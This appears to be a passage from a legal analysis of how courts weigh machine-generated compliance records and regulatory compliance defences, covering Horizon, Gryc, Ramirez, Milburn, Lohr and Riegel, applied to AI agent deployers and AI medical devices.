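This establishes only that the record is authentic. Under the official note to Rule 902(13), a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". One route to authentication, Rule 901(b)(9), does require evidence that a process produces an accurate result, though some critics think its text wrongly mixes authentication with reliability. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a memo prepared for Furman's committee warned that abolishing the rule could have unintended consequences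 for simple machine-generated evidence.

Once the judge admits the record, the jury decides how much it proves. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, describe admissibility as a discrete decision and weight as a continuous one. They express weight with Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = ΛP(H) / (ΛP(H) + 1 − P(H)).

P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, P(H | E) is its probability afterward, and Λ is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The formula comes from work on fake images and recordings, but it also works for the email claim. Let H be the hypothesis that every email had a grant, and let E be a log with no exceptions.

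If the agent's software would leave out any unapproved email, its log will look clean whether or not the claim is true. Then Λ = 1, and the log should not change a juror's estimate of the probability that the claim is true. If comparing that log with the gateway's would expose nine out of ten false claims, a clean comparison is ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. A juror who began at 50% should then move to about 91%. Jurors do not calculate like this, but the example shows why a log written by a second system adds much more than a second signature on the agent's own log.

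The gateway in this example misses one false claim in ten, so an auditor using Zhao's method would still get the result "undecidable". A civil court could accept the firm's claim on the same evidence, because it normally needs only to find that a fact is more likely true than not.

Furman's committee has considered a stricter test for some AI evidence. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same output would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. Public comments were mixed, and most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require an expert in most cases, but did not advance it.

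Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's parent body also declined to act in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

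Rule 707 would probably not affect a gateway's delivery log, which is neither the output of an AI system nor an opinion. It could well apply to a safety filter's judgment that a message was harmless. The deployer would then normally need an expert to explain how the filter reliably reached that judgment, and would find it hard to avoid addressing the filter's published error rates.

Without such a rule, the law has a gap. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarizes an article in which Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents an ordinary witness from testifying to what ChatGPT concluded. By the same reasoning, no rule squarely prevents a deployer's manager from testifying that an AI system reviewed the agent's log and found no violations.

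### The Post Office Horizon convictions

Courts in England and Wales go further and presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone offering computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. Its repeal took effect in 2000, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*.

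At about that time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in the software produced false shortfalls in branch accounts. Prosecutors charged the subpostmasters who ran the branches with crimes such as theft and false accounting, and courts convicted hundreds of innocent people. Biles (2025), in *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence*, reports more than 700 prosecutions. Dillon, in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, reports over 900, probably because that figure includes cases that other prosecutors brought.

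Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute in 2024. The UK's benefits department had separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the reviews of those cases were slow and still unfinished.

The presumption required a subpostmaster to find evidence that Horizon had malfunctioned, when the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. When the UK Government announced a review of the rule, it blamed the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence about Horizon, and argued that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, but the presumption made those failures far more damaging, because a court that hears nothing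 about a system's faults will presume there were none. The government accepted that a change could help defendants challenge computer evidence and put more onus on whoever supplies it.

A hash chain would not have solved this problem, because faulty software can calculate a false shortfall and still produce a valid signature for it. The subpostmasters needed access to Horizon's error reports or an independent record of the money that had passed through their branches.

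The government's call for evidence ran from January 21 to April 15, 2025. The Ministry of Justice worried that cases would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device was working. Probable Futures, a group of academics, responded that the old section 69 and the presumption are both outdated, because the justice system now uses AI tools whose outputs are probabilities. After the public inquiry into Horizon published the first volume of its final report that July, Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* still described the presumption as current law and called for urgent reform.

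The Horizon cases were criminal, but a statute on AI agents could recreate their central problem in civil claims. Presuming that nobody has altered a signed record would do little harm, since the claimant's expert can check the signatures and hashes. A presumption that the record is accurate and complete would be much more dangerous, because the claimant would need evidence of missing or mistaken entries to rebut it, and most of that evidence would be on the deployer's systems.

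## Products that met the safety standard and still led to liability

Even if the deployer's record is accurate and complete, and nobody disputes that the agent followed its procedure, the court must still decide how much that compliance protects the deployer. American courts have often faced this question about products such as clothes, cars and medicines that met a safety standard set by Congress or a federal agency. They usually hold that compliance helps the defendant but does not end the claim.

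### The ordinary rule

The American Law Institute states the rule in three of its Restatements, which summarize the common law. Courts often follow them but don't have to.

- Section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers negligence. A defendant who complied with a statute or regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions.
- Section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Physical and Emotional Harm* keeps this rule and treats compliance as evidence of care. It also protects a defendant who could not have taken the further precaution without breaking a statute.
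- Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* covers defective products. Compliance is relevant to whether a product was defective, but only for the risks that the regulation was meant to reduce, and it is not conclusive.

Breaking a safety statute affects liability much more than complying with one. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), someone who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent the type of accident they caused and to protect people like the victim. Lawyers call this *negligence per se*.

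Suppose a city law requires landlords to keep apartments above 65°F in winter to protect tenants' health. If a property manager's AI agent lets a frail tenant's apartment fall to 50°F, the manager is negligent unless it has an excuse. Section 15 lists five excuses, including that obeying the law would have been more dangerous, for example because the boiler was leaking carbon monoxide. A manager that keeps the apartment at 66°F has obeyed the law, but could still be negligent if it knew that the tenant was ill and needed more warmth.

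The two effects differ because courts presume that safety standards are minimums. Let *s* be the level of care that the statute requires and *r* the level that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. If the statute sets a minimum, then *r* ≥ *s*. Anyone who falls below *s* also falls below *r*, but someone who reaches *s* may still fall below *r*. A court that finds negligence per se is therefore accepting the legislature's judgment that anything less than *s* is too little, but the legislature has usually made no judgment that *s* is always enough.

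According to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, a law review article, the drafters of the product liability Restatement declined to give compliance more weight and largely followed existing case law.

Pennsylvania gives compliance even less weight. Michael Sullivan was badly hurt when the platform of a mobile scaffold collapsed under him, and he sued the manufacturer in strict liability. The trial judge excluded evidence that the scaffold met federal workplace safety rules and an industry standard. When jurors asked whether the federal agency inspects every product, the judge told them not to consider the agency. Defense lawyers had to cover the certification stickers on the scaffold that the jurors examined. The jury awarded $2.5 million, and the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the result in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023).

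According to the lead opinion, compliance reflects the manufacturer's conduct, whereas strict liability concerns the product itself. A manufacturer may describe the features that made its product compliant, but may not tell the jury that the product met the standard. The distinction between conduct and product is hard to maintain in a design case. The trial judge had told the jurors to consider what "a reasonable manufacturer would design", and a safety standard seems relevant to that. Only three of the six justices joined the opinion, and Maggie Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* places Pennsylvania in a decided minority.

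### The pajamas that passed the federal test

On December 8, 1969, four-year-old Lee Ann Gryc reached across an electric stove to turn off a timer, and her pajama top caught fire. It burned for about 8 to 12 seconds before her mother put it out with a towel. Lee Ann suffered second- and third-degree burns over 20 percent of her body and was left with permanent scars. The fabric, an untreated cotton flannelette made by Riegel Textile, met the federal flammability standard.

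A jury awarded Lee Ann $750,000 in compensation and $1,000,000 in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld both awards in *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson Corp.* (1980).

Riegel argued that a company that obeyed federal law could not have the guilty state of mind that punitive damages require. Its argument depended on CS 191-53, a test that Congress wrote into the Flammable Fabrics Act of 1953. A tester dried a two-by-six-inch strip of fabric, mounted it at a 45-degree angle and held a small flame to it for one second. Brushed fabric such as flannelette passed if it did not catch fire or if the flame took more than four seconds to travel five inches. Riegel's flannelette passed because it did not catch fire in one second. When testers held the flame there longer, the strip took an average of 9.8 seconds to burn.

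An expert for the family dressed a child-sized mannequin in a copy of the pajamas and touched the hem to a heat source like the Grycs' burner. The fabric caught fire instantly, and the front burned from hem to neck in four or five seconds. Pajamas made of newsprint burned only slightly faster, yet newspaper passed the federal test with a 48 percent margin of safety.

Congress had mainly wanted to stop the sale of certain highly flammable synthetics, such as those in "torch sweaters", and had not tried to decide whether cotton nightwear was safe for children. The textile industry had devised the test, and in 1960 a Riegel vice president credited an industry association with guiding the government toward its regulations. The court found evidence that the test had protected the industry rather than the public.

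Riegel also knew that the test was unreliable. Its head of research told a senior official that newspaper and 19 other paper samples had passed. Another official had written in a 1956 memorandum, titled "Flammability Liability", that the company was sitting on "somewhat of a powder keg". Federal law did not stop Riegel from doing more. The family's experts testified that workable flame-retardant treatments had been available since the early 1960s, though Riegel's experts disputed this. In an April 1968 letter, a Riegel official reported satisfactory trials of treated flannelette but said that, because of the cost, the company would not use it until federal law required it.

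The court concluded that compliance with the test could be relevant to punitive damages but did not rule them out. It also rejected Riegel's preemption argument, holding that Congress had meant to displace conflicting state flammability regulations, not private lawsuits.

*Gryc* is a strong precedent against a defendant that relies on a standard it knows to be inadequate, but a weaker one against a defendant that relied in good faith on a sound test, because the court's reasoning depended heavily on the test's failings and Riegel's knowledge of them. Punitive damages are also harder to win in Minnesota now. The *Gryc* jury needed only to find reckless disregard more likely than not, but the Minnesota Legislature's current statute, *Punitive Damages*, requires clear and convincing evidence of deliberate disregard for others' rights or safety.

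A deployer could be in a similar position to Riegel. If its managers know that their safety filter misses about half of unsafe messages, proof that the filter ran will not show that they acted in good faith. Internal messages about the filter's failures could matter more to a jury than the signed record.

### Following the rest of the industry

Riegel at least involved a federal standard. Many deployers will have only evidence of common practice, such as competitors' use of the same filter or approval steps.

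The leading case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928, two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were each towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast. They passed a safe anchorage in Delaware in fair weather, met a gale off New Jersey and lost a barge each. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning that evening, but neither tug heard it because the only radio receivers on board were the masters' own, and they were out of order. Four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of a milder forecast that morning.

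The tugs' owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply receivers, and only one line did. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but held that the one does not define the other, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A suitable receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and the tugs were liable for not having one. (The barges were unseaworthy too, so each tug owed only half the damages for the loss of its barge.)

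Hand didn't need to go that far. He acknowledged that there was no settled custom, because some tugs carried receivers and others did not. But his broader statement, that a precaution can be necessary even if nobody in the industry takes it, is the one that bears on deployers. Proof that careful competitors also leave out the precaution is still useful evidence.

Hand also dismissed a federal radio statute as irrelevant to the risk that sank the barges, because it required a transmitter for calling for help, not a receiver for getting news.

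### When compliance is enough

In March 1986, a mother in California gave her son, Jorge Ramirez, who was less than four months old, three tablets of St. Joseph Aspirin for Children for what looked like a cold. He developed Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that studies had linked to aspirin, and was left blind and quadriplegic, with severe brain damage. The packaging warned about Reye's syndrome, but only in English, and his mother could read only Spanish. The manufacturer, Plough, had advertised the aspirin in Spanish in Los Angeles and New York and knew that many Hispanic families bought it.

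In *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993), the Supreme Court of California adopted the existing regulations, which required warnings only in English, as the standard of care. It ended the case, disagreeing with an appeals court that thought a jury should decide whether a reasonable company would have added a Spanish warning.

The court accepted that compliance is normally not a defense, but relied on the second half of a comment to section 288C, under which a judge or jury may accept the legal minimum as sufficient if there are no unusual circumstances and the case is of the ordinary kind that the lawmakers had in mind. Under a similar comment to section 4 of the product liability Restatement, which the American Law Institute published a few years later, compliance may be conclusive when the standard is recent, addresses the specific issue in the case, and came from a full, fair and expert process.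 The flammability test in *Gryc* would have met none of these conditions, because it was about 14 years old when Riegel made the fabric, Congress had aimed it at other materials, and the industry had devised it.

The aspirin rules were much more specific. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prescribed the subjects of the warnings and often their exact words. For a time it had also required makers of prescription drugs to supply Spanish leaflets on request, but the companies had trouble getting accurate translations, and the FDA later dropped the leaflet requirement altogether. California's legislature had passed many laws requiring translations of documents such as ballots and consumer contracts, but none for drug labels. The court inferred that the FDA and the legislature had deliberately chosen to require only English.

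It also doubted that juries could produce a workable rule. Americans speak more than 148 languages, and any nonprescription drug will eventually reach someone who reads only one of them. A company that feared a lawsuit from each of these buyers might fill the package with so many translations that people could no longer find the one they needed. A legislature could collect data on costs, label space and the number of people who would benefit, and then set a clear rule.

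The argument is weakest where it infers a decision from the FDA's silence. The agency had encouraged labels in other languages, so Plough was free to add Spanish, and the court could only presume that the agency had weighed the costs and decided against requiring it. Supporters of the family also proposed a much narrower duty, limited to the languages in which a company advertised. California already had statutes of this kind for some contracts, and the court took them as proof that the legislature could act if it wanted to, but a later statute would do little for a family already hurt.

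The court also limited its decision to nonprescription drugs and left open whether a company could be liable for misleading a buyer through foreign-language advertising. The family had also argued that Plough should have stopped selling the aspirin altogether. The court held that the FDA's view on this did not bind it but "deserves serious consideration", and found nothing in the evidence to cast doubt on that view.

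A deployer could rely on *Ramirez* if a regulator had specifically considered the precaution the plaintiff wanted, but the case would be little help to a deployer that wrote its own procedure.

### The Texas presumption

Some legislatures have replaced this case-by-case approach with a fixed rule. In 2003, Texas enacted section 82.008 of its Civil Practice and Remedies Code. The section presumes that a manufacturer or seller is not liable for a product's design if the design complied with mandatory federal safety standards that applied at the time of manufacture and "governed the product risk that allegedly caused harm".

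The plaintiff can rebut the presumption by proving either that the standards were inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information when the government was deciding whether the standards were adequate. The statute, which appears in FindLaw's *Compliance with Government Standards*, does not protect against claims over manufacturing defects.

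The condition about risk can keep the presumption from applying at all. In *Kia Motors Corp. v. Ruiz* (2014), an air bag failed to open, allegedly because of defective wiring. The car met a federal standard for how well air bags protect people when they open. The standard did not address how often air bags fail to open, so the presumption did not apply.

It did apply in the Supreme Court of Texas's *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, decided in June 2024. Milburn, who was 23, took an Uber in a 2011 Honda Odyssey and sat in the middle of the third row. The belt there hung from the ceiling and had a detachable anchor so that the seat could fold into the floor. The anchor was unfastened, so when Milburn pulled the belt across and buckled it at her left hip, her lap was unrestrained. A pickup truck hit the minivan, which overturned, and the shoulder strap caught her neck, leaving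 her quadriplegic.

In tests that Milburn's lawyers ran, 50 of 53 people fastened the unanchored belt incorrectly. The jury found the design negligent and the federal standard inadequate, and the trial court ordered Honda to pay just under $26 million. The state's supreme court reversed the judgment, and Milburn got nothing from Honda.

The court reasoned that a plaintiff must do more to rebut the presumption than prove the design defective. Otherwise the presumption would have no effect, because a plaintiff already has to prove a defect to win. Milburn's experts had criticized the belt, but one had not read the federal standards, and neither had properly examined how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) arrived at them. In 2004 the agency considered the risk that people would misuse detachable belts. It allowed them in the middle of folding seats, where the alternatives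 would cost more and take up cargo space, but not beside the doors, where manufacturers could anchor a belt to the roof or side pillar. It also required a key-like tool to release the anchor, to prevent accidental release.

According to the court, Milburn might have rebutted the presumption by showing that NHTSA had ignored misuse or considered only cost. New technology or new injury data might also have shown that the standard was out of date. Most plaintiffs will need a witness who knows how the agency makes its rules.

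Justice Devine, dissenting in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, objected that the statute contains no such requirements and lets the jury decide whether the standard was adequate. In his view, the majority had made a rebuttable presumption effectively conclusive. He pointed to Utah, where a plaintiff can rebut a similar presumption with the same proof that establishes the defect. Utah's courts think their presumption still helps manufacturers, because it impresses on jurors that compliance matters.

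The majority is right that the Texas statute makes adequacy a separate question. But Devine has a point about the practical effect, since few injured people can afford to retry a federal rulemaking. A "presumption" is thus a mild instruction to the jury in Utah but something close to immunity in Texas. The Texas court counted ten other states with similar presumptions, and found that only two of those statutes give any guidance on rebutting them. Kansas, for example, accepts proof that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions, which is close to the ordinary negligence test.

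Even the Texas version would not help a deployer whose agent followed a private policy, because it protects only compliance with mandatory federal standards.

### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

No other state gave drug makers as broad a defense as Michigan did, according to the Michigan Legislature's staff analysis *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024). From 1995, drug makers and sellers there were immune from product liability claims if the FDA had approved the drug as safe and effective, and if the drug and its label matched that approval when they left the company's control. Supporters had argued in 1995 that lawsuits discouraged research and raised insurance premiums. The immunity did not cover drugs sold after the FDA had ordered them off the market or withdrawn approval. A company also lost it by bribing an FDA official, or by intentionally withholding or misrepresenting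 information that would have led the agency to refuse or withdraw approval.

The immunity blocked government suits as well as patients' injury claims. The antipsychotic Risperdal caused some male patients to grow breasts. Male patients elsewhere shared in a settlement worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but courts dismissed the Michigan plaintiffs' claims. In 2011, the immunity also ended the state's own $20 million suit over the painkiller Vioxx, which increased the risk of heart attack and stroke. Michigan's attorney general had accused the manufacturer, Merck, of defrauding the Medicaid program by misrepresenting the drug's safety. The suit failed despite the immunity's exception for misrepresentation. The immunity also defeated opioid suits by the state and Monroe County.

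Unlike the Texas presumption, the immunity applied even if the regulator had not addressed the risk that caused the harm. Approval protected a drug maker even against claims over side effects that the FDA had not studied. Some dangers emerge only after many people have taken a drug, and supporters of repeal argued that lawsuits help bring them to the FDA's attention.

Opponents of repeal replied that the FDA's process is rigorous and that the exceptions dealt with bad actors. They proposed replacing the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that approved drugs are safe. Supporters of repeal answered that intentional misrepresentation is very hard to prove in a civil case.

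Michigan repealed the immunity in December 2023. In the State of Michigan's *Whitmer signs bipartisan bill to hold drug companies accountable* (2023), the bill's sponsor, Senator Jeff Irwin, welcomed the return of "vital access to justice". The repeal took effect on February 13, 2024, and does not revive claims for earlier injuries. As the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision*, drug makers still kept a rebuttable presumption of non-liability and caps on non-economic damages, such as those for pain and suffering. Federal preemption can also bar some claims over drug labels.

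## Medical devices: approval compared with clearance

Michigan's immunity covered any drug the FDA had approved. Federal law gives makers of some medical devices similar protection in every state through preemption, but only when the agency has examined the device closely and found it reasonably safe.

### Two routes to market

Until 1976, the states could supervise new medical devices largely as they saw fit. Then the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to serious infections and several deaths, failed and drew thousands of lawsuits. Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sort devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I and powered wheelchairs are in Class II. Class III includes replacement heart valves and other devices that sustain life or could do serious harm.

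A new Class III device normally needs *premarket approval*. The maker submits an application, often several volumes long, with all known safety studies, a full description of the components and manufacturing methods, and the proposed label. The FDA weighs the probable benefits and risks, and approves the device only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. An approved device can still be dangerous. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court gave the example of a heart pump for children that the agency approved although fewer than half of the children using it survived. After approval, the maker needs the FDA's permission for any change to the design, manufacturing process or label that would affect safety or effectiveness.

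The other main route is *510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the Act. The FDA asks only whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. Congress had let devices from before 1976 stay on sale without approval, and it created this route so that the makers of those older devices would not have a monopoly. Clearance soon became the normal route, and in 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and approved 32.

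In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court put the average review at 1,200 hours for premarket approval and 20 hours for 510(k) clearance. Both figures come from congressional hearings in 1987, so they are poor evidence of how long the FDA takes now, but they shaped the Court's view of the two routes.

### The pacemaker lead

In October 1982, Medtronic notified the FDA that it planned to sell the Model 4011 pacemaker lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The agency cleared the lead at the end of November. Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with one of these leads in 1987. The pacemaker failed three years later, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. Lohr and her husband sued Medtronic in Florida for negligence and strict liability.

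Medtronic argued that the preemption clause in the 1976 Act barred all of the Lohrs' claims. The clause forbids states to impose on a device "any requirement" that relates to safety or effectiveness and is "different from, or in addition to," the federal requirements. The Supreme Court held that the clause barred none of the claims.

The claim about the lead's design survived because the FDA had never required a particular design. The justices adopted the lower court's description of the 510(k) process as "focused on equivalence, not safety". A new device that is equivalent to a dangerous older one may be just as dangerous. The FDA had warned Medtronic by letter that clearance did "not in any way denote official FDA approval", and that creating the impression of official approval would count as misbranding.

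Federal rules governed how Medtronic made and labeled the lead, but they applied to almost all devices. One required workers to be "clean, healthy, and suitably attired" where that affected a device's safety. The Court contrasted such rules with a case in which the government had weighed the competing interests, reached a clear conclusion and imposed it on manufacturers through a specific mandate. Geistfeld's test for a complete compliance defense similarly depends on whether the regulator considered and rejected the precaution the plaintiff wanted.

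### From "requirements" to tort duties

The word "requirement" in the clause most obviously means a state statute or regulation. A jury's verdict orders the defendant to pay money, and the defendant may keep selling the same product, so it is unclear why the clause should affect lawsuits at all.

Justice Breyer answered in his separate opinion in *Lohr* with a hypothetical in which a federal rule requires a two-inch wire in a hearing aid and a state agency requires a one-inch wire. The clause plainly displaces the state agency's rule. If the state has no such rule but a jury finds a manufacturer negligent for using a wire longer than one inch, the effect on the manufacturer is the same. Breyer thought it would be strange to give one jury more power than a state agency or legislature. Four other justices also accepted that tort duties could be requirements, but this made no difference to Lohr's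 claims.

The difference between approval and clearance decided Riegel v. Medtronic. In 1996, Charles Riegel had a heart attack, and his doctor used Medtronic's Evergreen Balloon Catheter to widen a coronary artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval in 1994. Its label advised against use in arteries as diseased as Riegel's and warned against inflating the balloon beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst on the fifth. Riegel went on life support and needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife, Donna, sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design, label and manufacture. Donna continued the case after his death.

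Justice Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, reasoned in two steps:

1. Federal law imposed requirements on this particular catheter. The FDA had reviewed the device itself for safety, and Medtronic had to make it with almost no deviation from the approved application.
2. New York tort law would add different requirements. Negligence and strict liability both depend on the breach of a legal duty, so a verdict against the approved design would mean that state law required Medtronic to make a different catheter. The Court had already read "requirements" in the federal pesticide statute to include such duties in 2005.

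The clause therefore barred the claims about the catheter's design and label, and any claim that Medtronic should have made it differently than the FDA had approved. Scalia added that a jury is a poor judge of such trade-offs because it sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. A state rule that made catheters safer but less effective could cause more deaths than it prevented.

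Both cases involved Medtronic and the same clause. The important difference is that the FDA had judged the catheter reasonably safe, and the company then had a legal duty to keep to the approved version. Neither was true of the pacemaker lead.

That duty has exceptions. According to a footnote in *Lohr*, FDA rules let the maker of an approved device make certain safety changes to labeling, quality control and manufacturing without waiting for permission. This freedom would matter a great deal under an ordinary compliance defense, because a careful company might have made those changes. It matters less under the preemption clause, because a state duty to make a change that federal law only permits is still "in addition to" the federal requirements.

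### Ginsburg's dissent

Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter in *Riegel*, argued that Congress had never meant to stop patients from suing. Before 1976, several states had started regulating devices themselves, and California required its own approval before a device could go on sale. She thought Congress wrote the clause to bring these state systems under the FDA's control. Hundreds of Dalkon Shield lawsuits were under way at the time, but nothing in the record suggested that Congress wanted to end such suits. The Act also gave injured patients no federal right to compensation. Ginsburg found it hard to believe that Congress, in a law intended to protect patients, had removed their only remedy without saying so.

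She also doubted that approval could replace lawsuits. A former chief counsel of the FDA had written that even the most thorough review may miss problems that appear only after long use. The agency had once regarded approval and tort liability as separate protections, though by the time of the case it supported Medtronic. The FDA reviews new drugs at least as rigorously as devices, yet courts had overwhelmingly allowed patients to sue over drugs.

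Ginsburg would have put approved catheters under roughly the same rule as pajamas or cars. Medtronic could still have won by showing an actual conflict between the FDA's decision and the Riegels' claims. It could also have offered the approval as evidence of reasonable care, as most states allow.

Justice Stevens accepted Ginsburg's account of the history but voted with the majority because he thought the clause's wording went further than Congress had foreseen. His reading seems the most convincing. The majority never produced good evidence that Congress had wanted to end these lawsuits, and its point about juries would apply equally to drugs, for which Congress wrote no such clause. Medtronic's protection therefore required both a deep review by an outside agency and a statute that made the review a bar to these lawsuits.

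Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues (2026) warn in *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation* that inconsistent state rules on medical AI could recreate the fragmented system that existed before 1976. On Ginsburg's account, that history supports displacing separate state approval systems, but it is a weaker argument for ending patients' lawsuits.

### Claims that survive approval

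Approval protects a device only as the FDA approved it. If the maker departs from the approved design or process, a patient can bring a *parallel claim*, a state tort claim that enforces the same duty as the federal rule. The Supreme Court reasoned in 1996 that such a claim does not add to the federal requirements, because the threat of damages "merely provides another reason for manufacturers to comply" with duties they already have. A state may also require the patient to prove more, such as negligence, since this makes the state's duty narrower than the federal one.

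Manufacturing records can decide a parallel claim. Suppose the approved process for a balloon catheter requires the factory to pressure-test every balloon before shipping it. If the record for a patient's catheter shows no test, the patient has evidence that the maker broke the federal requirement and was careless under state law. If a reliable record shows that the balloon passed every required test, the maker has a strong defense. It does not have to prove that the approved process was adequate, because the preemption clause bars the patient from challenging that process.

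The Riegels had a claim of this kind, that Medtronic had been negligent because it failed to follow federal standards in making the catheter. The trial court let the claim proceed but later granted Medtronic summary judgment, finding no factual dispute that needed a trial, and the appeals court agreed. Proving that Medtronic departed from the standards might not have been enough, because the doctor had exceeded the pressure limit on the label and the Riegels would also have had to show that the departure, not the excess pressure, made the balloon burst.

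A signed compliance record would be more useful here than in any of the earlier cases, because it can help prove the point in dispute. It would still have the usual weaknesses, since a factory's log may omit a failed test and the maker, not the patient, holds the records.

Patients cannot get around the approval by arguing that the maker deceived the FDA. The Supreme Court's *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) concerned bone screws made by AcroMed. In 1984, the company applied for 510(k) clearance to sell its device for spinal surgery, and the FDA refused. A second application, with help from the consulting firm Buckman, also failed, partly because the device posed risks that other spinal systems did not. In December 1985, AcroMed and Buckman split the device into plates and screws, renamed them, and applied to sell them for use in arm and leg bones. The FDA cleared them two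 months later.

Surgeons put the screws in patients' spines anyway. Using a device for a purpose that the FDA has not authorized, called *off-label* use, is legal and common. About 2,300 lawsuits followed. Many of the plaintiffs alleged that Buckman and AcroMed had lied to the FDA about the intended use, and that the screws would otherwise never have reached the market.

The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted these fraud claims by implication, rather than through the clause in the 1976 Act. The FDA can investigate and punish fraud itself, and it does so while weighing other aims, such as getting useful devices to patients quickly. If juries in fifty states could also punish fraud on the agency, companies might send the FDA large amounts of unnecessary information, or might not seek clearance for devices with valuable off-label uses. The claims also had no basis in traditional tort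 law, since they existed "solely by virtue of" federal disclosure rules.

Together, *Riegel* and *Buckman* leave few claims open to a patient hurt by an approved device. The patient must show that the maker broke a federal requirement, or *Riegel* bars the claim. The maker must also have owed a similar duty under state tort law, or *Buckman* may bar it. A claim of careless manufacturing can meet both conditions, because manufacturers owed a duty of care long before Congress regulated devices.

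Justices Stevens and Thomas would also have left room for a patient's suit if the FDA itself had found fraud and taken the product off the market, because they saw no reason why such a suit would interfere with the agency's work. The majority's reasoning casts some doubt on the exceptions in the Texas and Michigan statutes for companies that misled regulators. Under those exceptions, the patient uses the deception to defeat a defense instead of suing over it, but still has to prove to a state court that the company deceived the agency.

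### The route that AI devices take

Almost all AI-enabled devices have reached the American market through clearance. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, analyzed every entry on the FDA's public list up to June 2026:

| Route | Authorizations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | 96.2% |
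| De Novo | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% |
| Total | 1,614 | 100% |

*De Novo* is a route for new kinds of device that pose low or moderate risk and have no predicate. A device granted De Novo status can then serve as a predicate for others. Of the 40 De Novo grants, 22 created categories that had 181 later clearances in total.

Most makers of medical AI are therefore in the same position as Medtronic with its pacemaker lead. A patient can sue them over a defective design, and the clearance will not normally end the claim. According to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, the patient would have to show that a reasonable alternative was available, such as a different dataset or a clearer user interface. Makers of the few devices with premarket approval have much stronger protection. Neither Supreme Court decision settled the effect of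 a De Novo grant.

Makers could argue that clearance involves more scrutiny now than it did in 1982. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists performance testing among the things the FDA compares, and the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page refers to a "focused review" of safety and effectiveness. The gap in calendar time is also smaller than the old figures for hours might suggest. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* reports a median of 134 days to clear an AI device and 349 days to approve one, though calendar days do not measure how much work the reviewers did.

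Alshahrani, however, cites research that traced many cleared AI devices back to predicates with no AI in them. Equivalence to such a device may show little about an AI model's errors. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications and found only three devices whose studies had measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. This makes it harder to argue that a regulator has already weighed the other devices' benefits and risks to patients, though it does not show that those devices are unsafe.

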